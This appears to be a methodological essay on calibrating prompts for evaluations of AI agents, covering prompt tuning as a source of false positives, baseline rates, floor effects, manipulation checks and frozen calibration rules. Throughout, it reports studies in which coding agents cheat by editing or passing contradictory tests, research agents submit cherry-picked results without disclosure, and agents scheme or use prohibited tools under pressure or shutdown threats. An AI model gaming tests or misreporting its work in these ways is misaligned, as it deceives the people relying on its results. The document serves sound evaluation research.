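Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much results can vary when a researcher chooses the model, the materials and the analysis as well as the prompt. The simulation concerned *anchoring*, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, three system prompts (a human-like persona, a promised incentive, or none), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. This produced 2,430 specifications, each a defensible way to run the experiment.

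For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimates towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by choosing the specification. Checking that several models agree does little to prevent this if the researcher also chooses the models. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and at least one set of three may well agree on the hoped-for result, which Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness".

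The simulation does not measure prompt sensitivity in the narrow sense. Noise alone would put the extremes of 2,430 estimates far apart, and some of the factors, such as the question and the size of the anchor, change the experiment itself. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

A much larger study, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), measured how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions by using models to label texts for social science research, for example as economically left-wing or right-wing sentences from a party manifesto. The team took 37 labelling tasks from published work, with five to seven prompts for each, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than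 in the other", once with human labels and once with each model's labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. A search over many configurations would produce similar rates by chance. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 configurations, and 35 independent tests at the 5% level have an 83% chance of at least one false positive. The observed 69.7% is lower, probably because all the configurations label the same texts and make many of the same mistakes.

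Even without any search, a single configuration of GPT-4o, picked without regard to its result, gave a false positive in 26% of the cases where the two groups of texts did not differ, instead of the nominal 5%. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion, including missed and reversed effects, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. A likely reason is that a model's labelling errors fall unevenly on the two groups, which creates a difference that the same configuration would find again in new texts. Some of these false positives may be real differences that the human labels missed, although Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates hold up fairly well when they allow for this.

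Their regression attributes less than 1% of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion to prompt engineering, but a researcher can still search through paraphrases for one that gives the desired result. The regression explains only about 15% of the variance, and it covers just two features of a prompt: whether it includes worked examples and how detailed it is. It leaves out the choice between paraphrases. It also includes labelling accuracy as a separate factor, so if a prompt helps by making the labels more accurate, the benefit counts under accuracy. The finding means that following good prompting style offers little protection on average.

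The study's models labelled texts and did not act over several steps, so their closest counterpart in an agent evaluation is the judge that scores the transcripts. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until the two conditions differ is doing what Baumann and colleagues describe, even if the agent's prompt was already fixed.

### Tuning on format errors, on the baseline and on the effect

How much harm tuning does depends on the result the evaluator looks at when choosing a prompt.

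The safest reason to rewrite a prompt is that the agents' output is unusable, for instance because the scorer cannot read the format of their code. If the teammate's message has no effect under any wording, this kind of tuning leaves the false-positive rate of a fresh confirmatory run at 5%. It can still change the baseline, as the ten-review format did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can also bias the effect if the evaluator discards unreadable submissions and one condition produces more of them. Suppose 42 of 84 agents cheat in each condition, but the message leads 12 honest agents to add comments that break the format. Dropping those submissions leaves 42 cheats in 72 runs, or 58%, against 50% in the control condition, which creates a false effect of 8 points.

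Choosing a wording by its baseline rate prevents the effect from influencing the choice, but it can make the baseline look higher than it is. Suppose agents cheat 10% of the time under every wording, and the evaluator tries up to fifteen wordings with 20 runs each, accepting the first that reaches 20%. Each wording has a 13% chance of passing by luck, so the evaluator has an 88% chance of accepting one. The confirmatory run will then have a true baseline of only 10%, which leaves little room to detect a decrease. If the evaluator also counts the accepted wording's tuning runs as control runs in the test, the message will seem to reduce cheating even if it has no effect.

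Moving the baseline also changes the size of a real effect in percentage points, as in the earlier example of the warning. The effect is still real, but its measured size holds only at that baseline.

Tuning a prompt on the effect itself can bias conclusions about whether the effect exists, its direction and its size, and it exposes the evaluator to both selection errors. This is easy to do by accident, because an evaluator who means to check only the format or the baseline, but can see the results of both conditions, can end up preferring the prompt with the larger difference.

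### How it happens without intent

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare adjusting prompts to *p-hacking*, in which a researcher varies the analysis until a test becomes significant. They propose the term "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for changing prompts until the results match a hypothesis the researcher already holds, and they stress that this can be inadvertent. Their paper is an opinion piece without an experiment, and it concerns language models used to analyse data. Their main advice is to avoid using the models for most analysis, which does not help an evaluator who is studying how a model behaves. But the same process can occur in evaluations.

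Tuning a prompt until an effect appears usually looks like debugging. The evaluator runs the first prompt, finds no effect, and sees in the transcripts that several agents never opened the chat. After fixing this, the evaluator still finds no effect and thinks the teammate's message may be too short to be convincing. A longer message also produces no effect, but one appears after the evaluator clarifies who the teammate is. Each repair had a good reason, but the evaluator would probably not have looked so closely for faults if the first run had shown the effect. If there is no true effect, four rounds of this give a 10% chance of a significant increase, compared with 2.5% for one round. Writing down which faults justify a repair before the results are known would remove most of this difference in scrutiny.

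The evaluator may not need to repair a prompt at all, because several sensible prompts can give different answers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had the model Mistral label opinions about abortion. Mistral labelled 37.1% of them "against" under a prompt framed around safety and 53.9% under one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correct share was 67.5%, well above both results. Each prompt can be justified, so a researcher who preferred one of the two results could sincerely defend choosing the prompt that produced it.

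Handing the work to an AI agent makes such searches easier. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for people who compare two versions of a product. Users sometimes got the result they wanted by asking "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" (statistically significant). Checking each further metric or time window took one request and a few seconds.

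Agents can also select favourable results without such a request. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case where research agents performed many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without it. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four agents worked on simulated forecasting problems. When there was nothing to predict, each agent falsely claimed that its model would beat the benchmark more often than a conventional test gave a false positive. Adding one sentence that specified a 5% significance level reduced these false claims for the three commercial agents, but it also made them miss more real effects.

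An agent can also widen the search by changing the rule for success. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told coding agents to choose the defensible analysis closest to the hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, one agent then counted a hypothesis as supported if either of two results was significant, compared with 1 of 20 runs under neutral instructions. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. The rule is still a problem because two independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive almost 10% of the time.

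AI agents do not always select favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), seven of eleven people had expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick, but a review of the agents' raw output and code found no significant case of reward hacking, which the study defined as deceiving the grader into a high score for an unsupported claim. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This evidence comes from two papers, so it does not show how often agents select favourable results.

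### When searching for a prompt is legitimate

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) reply directly to Kosch and Feger and defend searching for prompts. In their view, a language model can answer questions only as part of a system that also includes a prompt and a method of sampling text. If a better prompt gives better results, that is a capability of the system with that prompt, much as a program's speed is a property of the program and its hardware together. They think the real problem is too little prompt optimisation. They also point to discoveries researchers have made by trying out prompts, such as the finding that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's performance on mathematics problems.

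This argument is sound for claims that something can happen. One genuine transcript is enough to show that an agent can tamper with a test despite an explicit rule against it, even if the evaluator tried 200 prompts to get that transcript. The other 199 do not count against the claim, because the claim is not about how common the behaviour is. A company that wants to know whether its agent could ever leak customer data has good reason to search hard for a prompt that makes it do so.

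Luck can still mislead a search for a capability. A model that guesses on four-option questions has a 1 in 64 chance of getting three in a row right. Over 100 independent attempts with different prompts, the chance of at least one perfect score is 79%. The evaluator should therefore test the winning prompt on new questions before claiming that the model can answer them. Fresh data is also needed to confirm a claim that some prompt exists under which a teammate's message raises cheating. That prompt can be unusual, because the claim is only that such a prompt exists.

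Holtzman and Tan separate exploratory prompting, which looks for new behaviour, from prompting studies, which vary prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis. In one of their examples, later work narrowed an early discovery. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2023 that an early version of GPT-4 had a range of surprising abilities, but a later study by McCoy and colleagues found that some of them did not generalise. The model could decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. This success did not establish a general ability to handle such ciphers, because the model had trouble encoding text with the same cipher and did much worse with shifts that are rare on the internet.

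If an evaluator searches for a prompt that produces a lot of cheating and finds one with a 60% rate, that rate describes agents' behavior under that prompt. It is probably near the top of the range, and it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat under the instructions that users actually write. Holtzman and Tan's own argument implies the same limit, because if results belong to the whole system, the evaluator cannot attribute the rate to the model alone. Comparisons between models are also less reliable when the evaluator has tuned the prompt on only one of them. If gpt-5.6-luna cheats more than gpt-4.1 under a prompt chosen to make gpt-5.6-luna cheat, the difference may come partly from the choice of prompt.

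If an evaluator freezes the prompt and does fresh runs that differ only in the teammate's message, they can conclude that the message caused the difference in cheating under that prompt. They cannot conclude that teammates' messages cause cheating in general, or that agents cheat because they trust their teammates. Tuning may have produced a prompt in which the message has an effect only because another sentence hints that cheating is acceptable. To find out, the evaluator would have to remove that sentence and rerun both conditions.

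## When does a prompt leave room for an effect to show?

Suppose a teammate's message triples the odds of cheating (the share of runs with cheating divided by the share without). If agents cheat in 50% of runs without the message, they cheat in 75% with it, a gap of 25 percentage points. If they cheat in only 2% of runs without the message, the same tripling raises the rate to just under 6%, which leaves the evaluator a gap of about 4 points to detect.

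For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the usual approximation for the number of runs per condition is

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the rate with the message. The table applies it to messages that triple the odds or cut them to a third.

| Baseline | Rate if odds triple | Runs per condition | Rate if odds fall to a third | Runs per condition |
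|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 410 | 0.7% | 1,180 |
| 10% | 25% | 97 | 3.6% | 240 |
| 20% | 43% | 61 | 7.7% | 120 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 | 25% | 55 |
| 80% | 92% | 120 | 57% | 61 |
| 90% | 96% | 240 | 75% | 97 |

The figures assume independent runs, and they are rough at 2%, where the normal approximation works poorly. They still show that the acceptance range should depend on whether the evaluator expects an increase or a decrease. An increase is hard to detect from a 90% baseline, but detecting a decrease from it takes only 97 runs, less than twice the number needed at 50%. An evaluator who expects a warning to reduce cheating could reasonably accept any baseline from 40% to 90%.

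If the warning removes a fixed number of points instead of dividing the odds, a high baseline makes the effect easier to detect. Detecting a 15-point drop takes 97 runs from a baseline of 90% and about 167 from a baseline of 50%, because outcomes vary less near the ends of the scale. A floor or ceiling is therefore a problem because it shrinks the effect, not because it adds noise.

A high baseline also has a drawback, because almost anything that disturbs the agents will lower it. A warning might reduce cheating only because it makes the chat longer, so the control condition should contain a neutral message of similar length. The evaluator can also check whether the decrease still appears when the baseline is further from the ceiling. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), language model judges gave lower scores in one condition than in the baseline, and the drops tended to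 be larger where scores had started near the maximum of 5. But 50 of the 60 comparisons that started lower also showed a drop, so the ceiling could not explain the whole result. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) similarly recalculated some of its peer-pressure results using only items with a baseline below 0.9.

A longer rating scale does not always make room for an effect to show. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) extended a scale from 0–10 to 0–20 while preparing its pilot. Under a permissive prompt, Google's Gemini still gave the candidate it was affiliated with 20 out of 20 on every criterion, and gave equally qualified candidates 0. The longer scale could not remove this ceiling because it came from the model's behaviour.

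### One prompt, seven baselines

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a study similar to the coding example. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told agents to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task is accepted when all tests pass. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or if its final code passed the contradictory test.

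The study compared three levels of pressure: none, a history of repeated failure and criticism, and a threat of shutdown. In half the runs, the prompt also said that a human auditor would review every file change. Five models did each task once under each of the six combinations, for a total of 600 runs. Ozer and Nti later added two models as an exploratory extension.

| Model | Cheating, all runs | Without auditor note | With auditor note |
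|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across the five original models, agents cheated in 264 of 600 runs, or 44%. An evaluator who calibrated on that average would accept the prompt, although two of the five models never cheated and so could not show a decrease. An acceptance range of 20% to 80%, applied to each model, would have excluded GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi, which cheated in 97% and 95% of runs without the auditor note and showed the clearest responses to it.

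In an exploratory comparison of the three original models that cheated at all, repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it at 67%. The registered test pooled the two kinds of pressure and gave an odds ratio of 1.76 (p = 0.046, or 0.093 after correction for multiple tests), so Ozer and Nti report the hypothesis as unsupported. They suggest that models may take an explicit threat of replacement as a sign of a test, whereas criticism for failed attempts looks like ordinary work. If so, an evaluator who adds pressure to overcome a floor effect may make the prompt less believable without increasing cheating.

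Ozer and Nti also found a floor effect in a separate part of the study, where models only said what they would do in a workplace dilemma. In a pilot, models chose the improper shortcut in 2 of 136 answers. The researchers replaced the shortcuts with more ambiguous ones, but models answering as themselves still chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 cases. When prompted to assume human-like impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they chose a shortcut in 64 of 700 cases.

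### When an average of 50% hides two extremes

The same problem can arise across tasks. Suppose agents cheat in 42 of 84 runs, with six runs on each of 14 tasks. They may have cheated about half the time on every task, or every time on seven tasks and never on the other seven. In the second case, each task is at its floor or ceiling, and a message that triples the odds of cheating will barely change the cheating rate.

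Even a partial split makes an effect smaller and harder to detect. If the true rate is 5% on half the problems and 95% on the rest, tripling the odds raises these rates to 14% and 98%. The average rises by 6 points, whereas it would rise by 25 if every problem started at 50%. Detecting those 6 points takes about 250 runs per condition if the analysis compares conditions within each problem, and about 1,100 if it pools runs across problems.

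*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a real distribution of this shape. In one of its setups, 45.8% of the scores for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, were at the floor and 54.2% were at the ceiling. The mean was near the middle of the scale, where there were no scores.

An evaluator can detect such a split by listing the rate for each task with an exact binomial interval. This interval contains the true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. It uses the binomial distribution itself instead of the normal approximation, which matters when counts are small. If agents cheat in 0 of 6 runs, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width, while the exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 46%. For 3 of 6, the exact interval runs from 12% to 88%.

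Six runs are therefore too few to estimate the rate for any one problem precisely. To show that a problem's rate is below 10%, the evaluator would need 36 runs with no cheating. But six runs per problem can be enough to show that rates differ between problems. If every problem had a true rate of 50%, only about 3% of them would come out at 0 of 6 or 6 of 6 by chance, so an evaluator who sees those results on most of the 14 problems can be confident that the rates are not all the same.

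A single number can summarise the split. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators report the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance in true rates between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between repeated runs within a task. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ_w² is the average of p(1−p) over the tasks, where p is a task's true rate. The ICC is 0 if fourteen tasks all have a true rate of 50%, and 1 if seven have a rate of 0% and seven have a rate of 100%.

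Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high ICC desirable because it means that one run gives a repeatable score. But it can be a disadvantage when testing the effect of a message. They point out that two evaluations can both show 73% accuracy but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The second has about twice as much variance within tasks, so a message has more room to change what agents do.

Their data show that an average score can suggest far more room for an effect than most of the questions leave. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. That puts the average p(1−p) at about 0.09, the value for a question that the model answers correctly 10% or 90% of the time.

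With few runs per task, the evaluator has to subtract run-to-run noise from the variance between tasks, as when comparing wordings. Without this correction, fourteen problems, all with a true rate of 50% and six runs each, would show an ICC of about 0.14. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this kind of correction and requires at least three completed runs for each combination it compares. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and 32 or more on complex ones.

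How much variation of each kind an experiment needs depends on its design:

- If both conditions use the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out. The evaluator needs tasks on which repeated runs vary, and an analysis that compares each task with itself.
- If each condition uses different tasks, differences in difficulty become noise. With seven tasks per condition and every task at 0% or 100%, the difference between conditions has a standard error of 27 points, and more runs per task cannot reduce it.
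- If the claim is about coding tasks in general, the evaluator needs many tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as within them, 100 tasks run 4 times give an average with a 68% smaller standard error than 10 tasks run 40 times.

Calibration therefore needs many runs on each task to find the stuck ones, while the confirmatory run gains more from additional tasks. Dropping the stuck tasks narrows the claim to tasks on which the agents' behaviour varies.

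In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets developers inspect and edit what a coding agent remembers between sessions. Before their study with 132 participants, they ran the agent alone, without accumulated memory, ten times on each of four work sessions. Its mean scores were 47.8%, 48.0%, 52.3% and 50.0% of the maximum, which they describe as "leaving room to observe both gains and losses".

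This check was sound in that it used only the agent-alone baseline, so it could not favour the new system. The baseline also remained fairly stable. Participants using automatic memory later scored 47.7%, those using a shared text file 51.1%, and those using MemoSync 59.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues report only the mean for each session. Sessions had between 5 and 11 scored items, such as whether a search returns matching apartments. A mean of 2.4 out of 5 could come from items that each pass about half the time, or from two that nearly always pass and three that nearly always fail. Publishing the pass rate for each item could have shown which was the case, although an item that failed all ten times might still have a true pass rate as high as 31%.

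### Does the message reach the agent?

A prompt can have an ideal baseline and still be useless if agents never see the text under test. Psychologists test for this with a *manipulation check*, which measures, separately from the main outcome, whether the difference between conditions reached the participants. In the coding example, the evaluator can count how many agents opened the chat after the teammate's message arrived but before submitting their code.

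The average effect shrinks when some agents don't read the message. Suppose the message raises cheating from 50% to 75% among agents that read it, but only 40% do. The average effect falls from 25 percentage points to 10, and the runs needed per condition rise from 55 to about 385. If no agent reads the message, a flat result is no evidence of how reading it would affect them. Agents can easily finish without reading it. In a pilot for a later peer-influence experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), none of the 36 agents that submitted right after their first test run had read the teammate's message.

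Logs of the agent's tool calls are better evidence of whether it read the message than its own account, and asking about the message would alter the prompt. A program can search the logs for the call that opens the chat. Where agents can open files in many ways, a language model can classify the logs, as in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries. Its classifier counts a file as read only if the log shows a call that accesses the contents, so editing or renaming the file isn't enough. It also returns "no" if the agent read any file outside a specified list. An evaluator using the classifier for a manipulation check would have to remove that rule, because an agent may read other files as well as the message.

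The evaluator can run this check during calibration without seeing the effect, by posting a neutral message such as "I'm starting on my task now" and counting how many agents open it. In the confirmatory run, the main analysis should still compare all agents in the two conditions. Agents that choose to read the chat may be more careful than others, so comparing only the readers with the whole control group could show a difference that the message did not cause. If unread messages have no effect, the evaluator can estimate the effect among readers by dividing the overall effect by the share of agents that read the message. Here that is 10/0.4, or 25 points.

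If agents are known to have opened a message, and the baseline left room for their behavior to change, then finding no effect is evidence that the message does little.

### Does a strengthened prompt still measure ordinary behaviour?

Many current models rarely misbehave under a plain prompt. An evaluator who requires a baseline misbehavior rate of at least 20% may therefore add pressure until enough agents misbehave. The experiment may then measure how agents respond to that pressure and provide little evidence about how they behave in ordinary use.

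Considerable evidence supports this objection. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, gave agents chances to pursue goals such as self-preservation or acquiring resources in four realistic settings. Scheming was close to zero at baseline, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt snippets written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but snippets taken from software that runs real agents rarely did. In settings like these, a rule requiring a 20% baseline will mostly select prompts that nobody uses in practice.

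Ozer and Nti's dilemmas show that variation in a measure does not guarantee that the measure predicts anything. Telling models to assume human impulses raised the rate of shortcuts above the floor, but the dilemmas did not identify the models that cheated when they had a task to do. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas each, and Gemini chose one twice, yet the three models cheated in 86%, 69% and 100% of the coding runs, respectively. This does not prove that the role-play instruction was at fault, because the dilemmas and the coding tasks differ in many ways besides the pressure.

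Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) argue in *PropensityBench* that safety-trained models will rarely choose a harmful option in a neutral context, and that pressure such as time limits or scarce resources can reveal weaknesses that a neutral test misses. They give agents a safe tool and a prohibited one for each task, but the safe tool always returns an error. They report results without pressure and at increasing levels of it, and use of the prohibited tool rises more steeply for some models than for others. A comparison of models at high pressure may therefore not hold at low pressure.

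Pressure can also come from the task instead of the prompt's wording. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes urgent commands and invented emergencies in a prompt from pressure that builds up as an agent works, when following the rules becomes slow, costly or impossible. A coding task with a faulty test creates the second kind of pressure and can produce plenty of cheating without threats. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) worded its prompts to minimise cheating, but GPT-5 cheated in 54% of the runs on one set of impossible tasks. In Ozer and Nti's study, the three original models that cheated did so 68% of the time with no added pressure.

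Even those rates depend on what the prompt leaves out. Ozer and Nti later added a sentence to the prompt telling models that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. Five of the seven models had cheated under the original prompt, in 88% of their matching runs, but with the added sentence none of the seven cheated in 280 runs. The original runs therefore measured how models resolve an unclear instruction, which is worth knowing because users do write unclear instructions, but is narrower than a general willingness to cheat.

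The objection is weaker when the research question is how agents respond under difficult conditions. For example, someone testing whether a warning stops cheating needs agents that would otherwise cheat. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately tests when agents scheme of their own accord and which factors let them succeed when the prompt guides them to scheme. A high rate in the guided test is not an estimate of how often agents scheme of their own accord.

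The simplest way to support claims about ordinary use is to run the plain prompt as well and publish its rate beside the calibrated one. If agents cheat in 0 of 300 plain runs, the exact confidence interval extends up to 1.2%, so readers can see how far the experiment is from normal conditions. If the prompt needs changing, text from real deployments or a harder task is easier to defend than an invented threat. The evaluator can also test the teammate's message at several levels of pressure. If the message triples the odds of cheating at each level, that gives some support for expecting a similar odds ratio in ordinary use, though a ratio measured at baselines of 30% and 60% may not hold at 0.1%.

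Sometimes the evaluator can avoid the extrapolation by paying for more runs. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 7,900 runs per condition. Ozer and Nti's 600 registered runs cost $14.23, so at the same price both conditions together would cost about $375. Long tasks on expensive models would cost far more, but for short coding tasks the evaluator can often afford enough runs to detect an effect at a low baseline, and can leave the prompt as users would write it.

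## How is a calibration rule written and frozen?

A calibration rule is complete if two people who apply it separately to the same runs must accept the same prompt. If the rule leaves a choice open, the evaluator will make that choice after seeing how the agents behaved.

Vaccaro's preregistration template includes an example calibration rule for a study that measures accuracy. If pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context to the prompt (tokens are the word pieces that models read). If it is above 90%, the researcher switches to harder items from a backup set. The researcher must choose both responses before the pilot, and so can't improvise one after seeing the results. Vaccaro offers the rule only as an illustration, and two people could still apply it differently because it doesn't specify the number of pilot runs, the content of the 500 tokens, or what to do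 if accuracy stays below 20%. An evaluator who uses such a rule has to specify all three.

### A pilot that checks only the instrument

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, give a fuller rule. They compare ways for AI agents to pass a user's requirements to one another. Their pilot used separate development tasks and checked only whether the set-up worked, without correct answers or estimates of any effect. It passed only if:

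- at most 10% of final answers had format failures overall, and at most 25% in any condition
- at most 10% of the coordinating agent's outputs were unreadable or empty in any condition
- at most 10% of the checking model's verdicts were unreadable
- the cost records were consistent for every run, and no integrity failure occurred.

The pilot failed once, and the study stopped until the researchers had written a new version of the preregistration. The coordinating agent's outputs had failed 67% of the time in two conditions, and every verdict from the checking model was unreadable because the model had wrapped valid answers in an extra label. Chen and colleagues changed the parser and added one sentence about format, making the same changes for all conditions, and the second pilot had no such failures. They later added two models without a pilot. One of them had format failures on 22% of tasks,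 which would have exceeded the 10% limit, so researchers should also state in the rule whether models added later have to pass a pilot.

With a pilot like this, the evaluator can't choose a prompt by its effect. But the pilot doesn't show whether the baseline leaves room for an effect, so the coding example also needs a rule about the baseline.

### What the rule has to settle

The *statistic* in the coding example is the number of control runs with cheating, as counted by a fixed version of the scorer. Some evaluators also check that agents can respond to the manipulation. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, ran such a check before studying how groups of agents react to rewards and controls. The agents chose positions on a line. To pass, their average position had to be at most 5.5 when the only reward was a bonus for position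 0, and at least 9.5 when the only reward peaked at position 12. The averages were 0 and 12 to 13. The whole check, which also tested whether agents could use the information they received, cost $8.76 of a $30 limit. Two earlier attempts with smaller models had failed because the instrument did not work. Such a check comes closer to measuring the effect under study than a baseline does. It is acceptable as a single pass-or-fail test at extreme settings, but using it to choose among prompts would mean selecting on the effect.

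For the *model*, Vaccaro asks for the exact version, the settings, the retry limits and the date of access. Even an exact version does not guarantee stable output. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent byte-identical requests to language model judges, and replays agreed at about 0.80, both on the same day and across days. The rule therefore needs repeated runs even if the temperature is zero. The evaluator should also test the planned settings with one request before the freeze, because models rejected the temperature settings fixed in both Qian's study and *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026), and both studies needed amendments.

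The evaluator should write all the *candidate prompts* in full and fix their order before calibration starts. If the evaluator writes each prompt only after reading the previous one's transcripts, the rule has to list every permitted edit, which is harder to do completely than listing the prompts. If the plainest prompt comes first, the evaluator adds pressure only when that prompt fails. If the confirmatory run will use several wordings, each candidate is a set of wordings, and the evaluator spreads the calibration runs over the set.

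*Errors and refusals* can decide whether a prompt passes. Suppose a prompt passes only if agents cheat in at least 20% of runs. If they cheat in 3 of 20 runs, the rate is 15% and the prompt fails. If the evaluator drops five unreadable submissions, the rate becomes 3 of 15, or 20%, and the prompt passes. Salomon and colleagues, who tested how invented biographies in the prompt affect a model's code, got six empty answers from GPT-5.5 that had hit the length limit. Four came from one biography and none from the control condition. The p-value of one main result was either 0.008 or 0.00003, depending on whether the empty answers were included. Both values were below the 0.0083 threshold, though 0.008 was barely so.

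Finally, the rule has to specify what the evaluator does if calibration fails. The plan in *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) linked every possible outcome, including a missed criterion, to a claim written in advance. A calibration rule only needs to state whether the evaluator stops or moves to a named alternative.

### A complete rule for the coding example

Suppose the evaluator plans a confirmatory run with 120 agents per condition. A complete rule could read as follows.

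| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Statistic | The number of control runs with cheating, counted by scorer version 1.0. The control condition contains a neutral message as long as the teammate's. Nobody runs the other condition. |
| Model | gpt-5.6-luna under its exact identifier, at the provider's default temperature, with at most 50 turns. |
| Tasks | The 20 development tasks on the frozen list, each run once per batch. |
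| Number of runs | One batch of 20. If the prompt passes, a second batch of 20 new runs. |
| Acceptance range | 4 to 16 runs with cheating in each batch, and at least 5 tasks whose two runs had different outcomes. |
| Candidates | Ten prompts, written in full and tried in the listed order, from the plainest to the one with the most added pressure. |
| Permitted edits | Only repairs to a fault that stops the runs from working, such as a wrong file path. The evaluator repairs all ten prompts in the same way and starts again from the first, at most once. |
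| Limit | Ten prompts and 400 runs, not counting runs before a repair. |
| Errors and refusals | The evaluator repeats a run up to twice after a provider error. Refusals, timeouts and unreadable submissions count as runs without cheating. More than two unreadable submissions in a batch reject the prompt. |
| Ties | The evaluator accepts the first prompt that passes and does not run the rest. |
| Failure | If no prompt passes, the evaluator reports all the rates and does not start the confirmatory run. |

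At least five of the 20 tasks must give different outcomes in their two runs because an average rate near 50% can come from mixing tasks that almost always pass with tasks that almost always fail. If every task had a true rate of 50%, about 10 would give different outcomes, and the chance of fewer than five doing so would be below 1%. If half the tasks had a rate of 5% and the other half 95%, the chance of five or more doing so would be only about 4%. This check needs no extra runs because the second batch uses the same tasks.

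Instead of accepting the first prompt that passes, the evaluator can run all ten and take the one closest to 50%. This takes more runs, and it often means passing over the plainest prompt because of a difference too small for 20 runs to measure. It also needs a tie-break, such as taking the earlier prompt on the list.

### How often does the rule accept a weak prompt?

The number of runs with cheating in a batch follows a binomial distribution if the runs are independent. For a prompt with true rate p, the chance of passing one batch is

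P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1−p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4 to 16,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from 20. The chance of passing two batches is the square of this. If all ten candidates have the same true rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰, where P is the chance for a single candidate. The table leaves out the requirement about the five tasks, which changes the results only slightly in these cases.

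| True rate | Passes one batch | Passes both batches | One of ten passes one batch | One of ten passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 13% | 1.8% | 76% | 16% |
| 15% | 35% | 12% | 99% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 35% | over 99% | 99% |
| 30% | 89% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.5% | over 99% | over 99% |

A single batch is enough to test one prompt, but it works badly when the evaluator is searching through several, as in the earlier example of fifteen wordings. If ten prompts each have a true cheating rate of 10%, the evaluator accepts one of them 76% of the time, and the accepted batch shows a convincing cheating rate of 22% on average. A second batch of new runs lowers the chance of accepting one to about 16%.

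The second batch adds 20 runs for a prompt with a true rate of 50%. If all ten prompts have a true rate of 10%, the expected total rises from 114 runs to about 209. Most of that increase comes from continuing the search after a chance pass that would have ended it under a single-batch rule. The stricter rule also rejects more usable prompts: one with a true rate of 30% passes 80% of the time instead of 89%.

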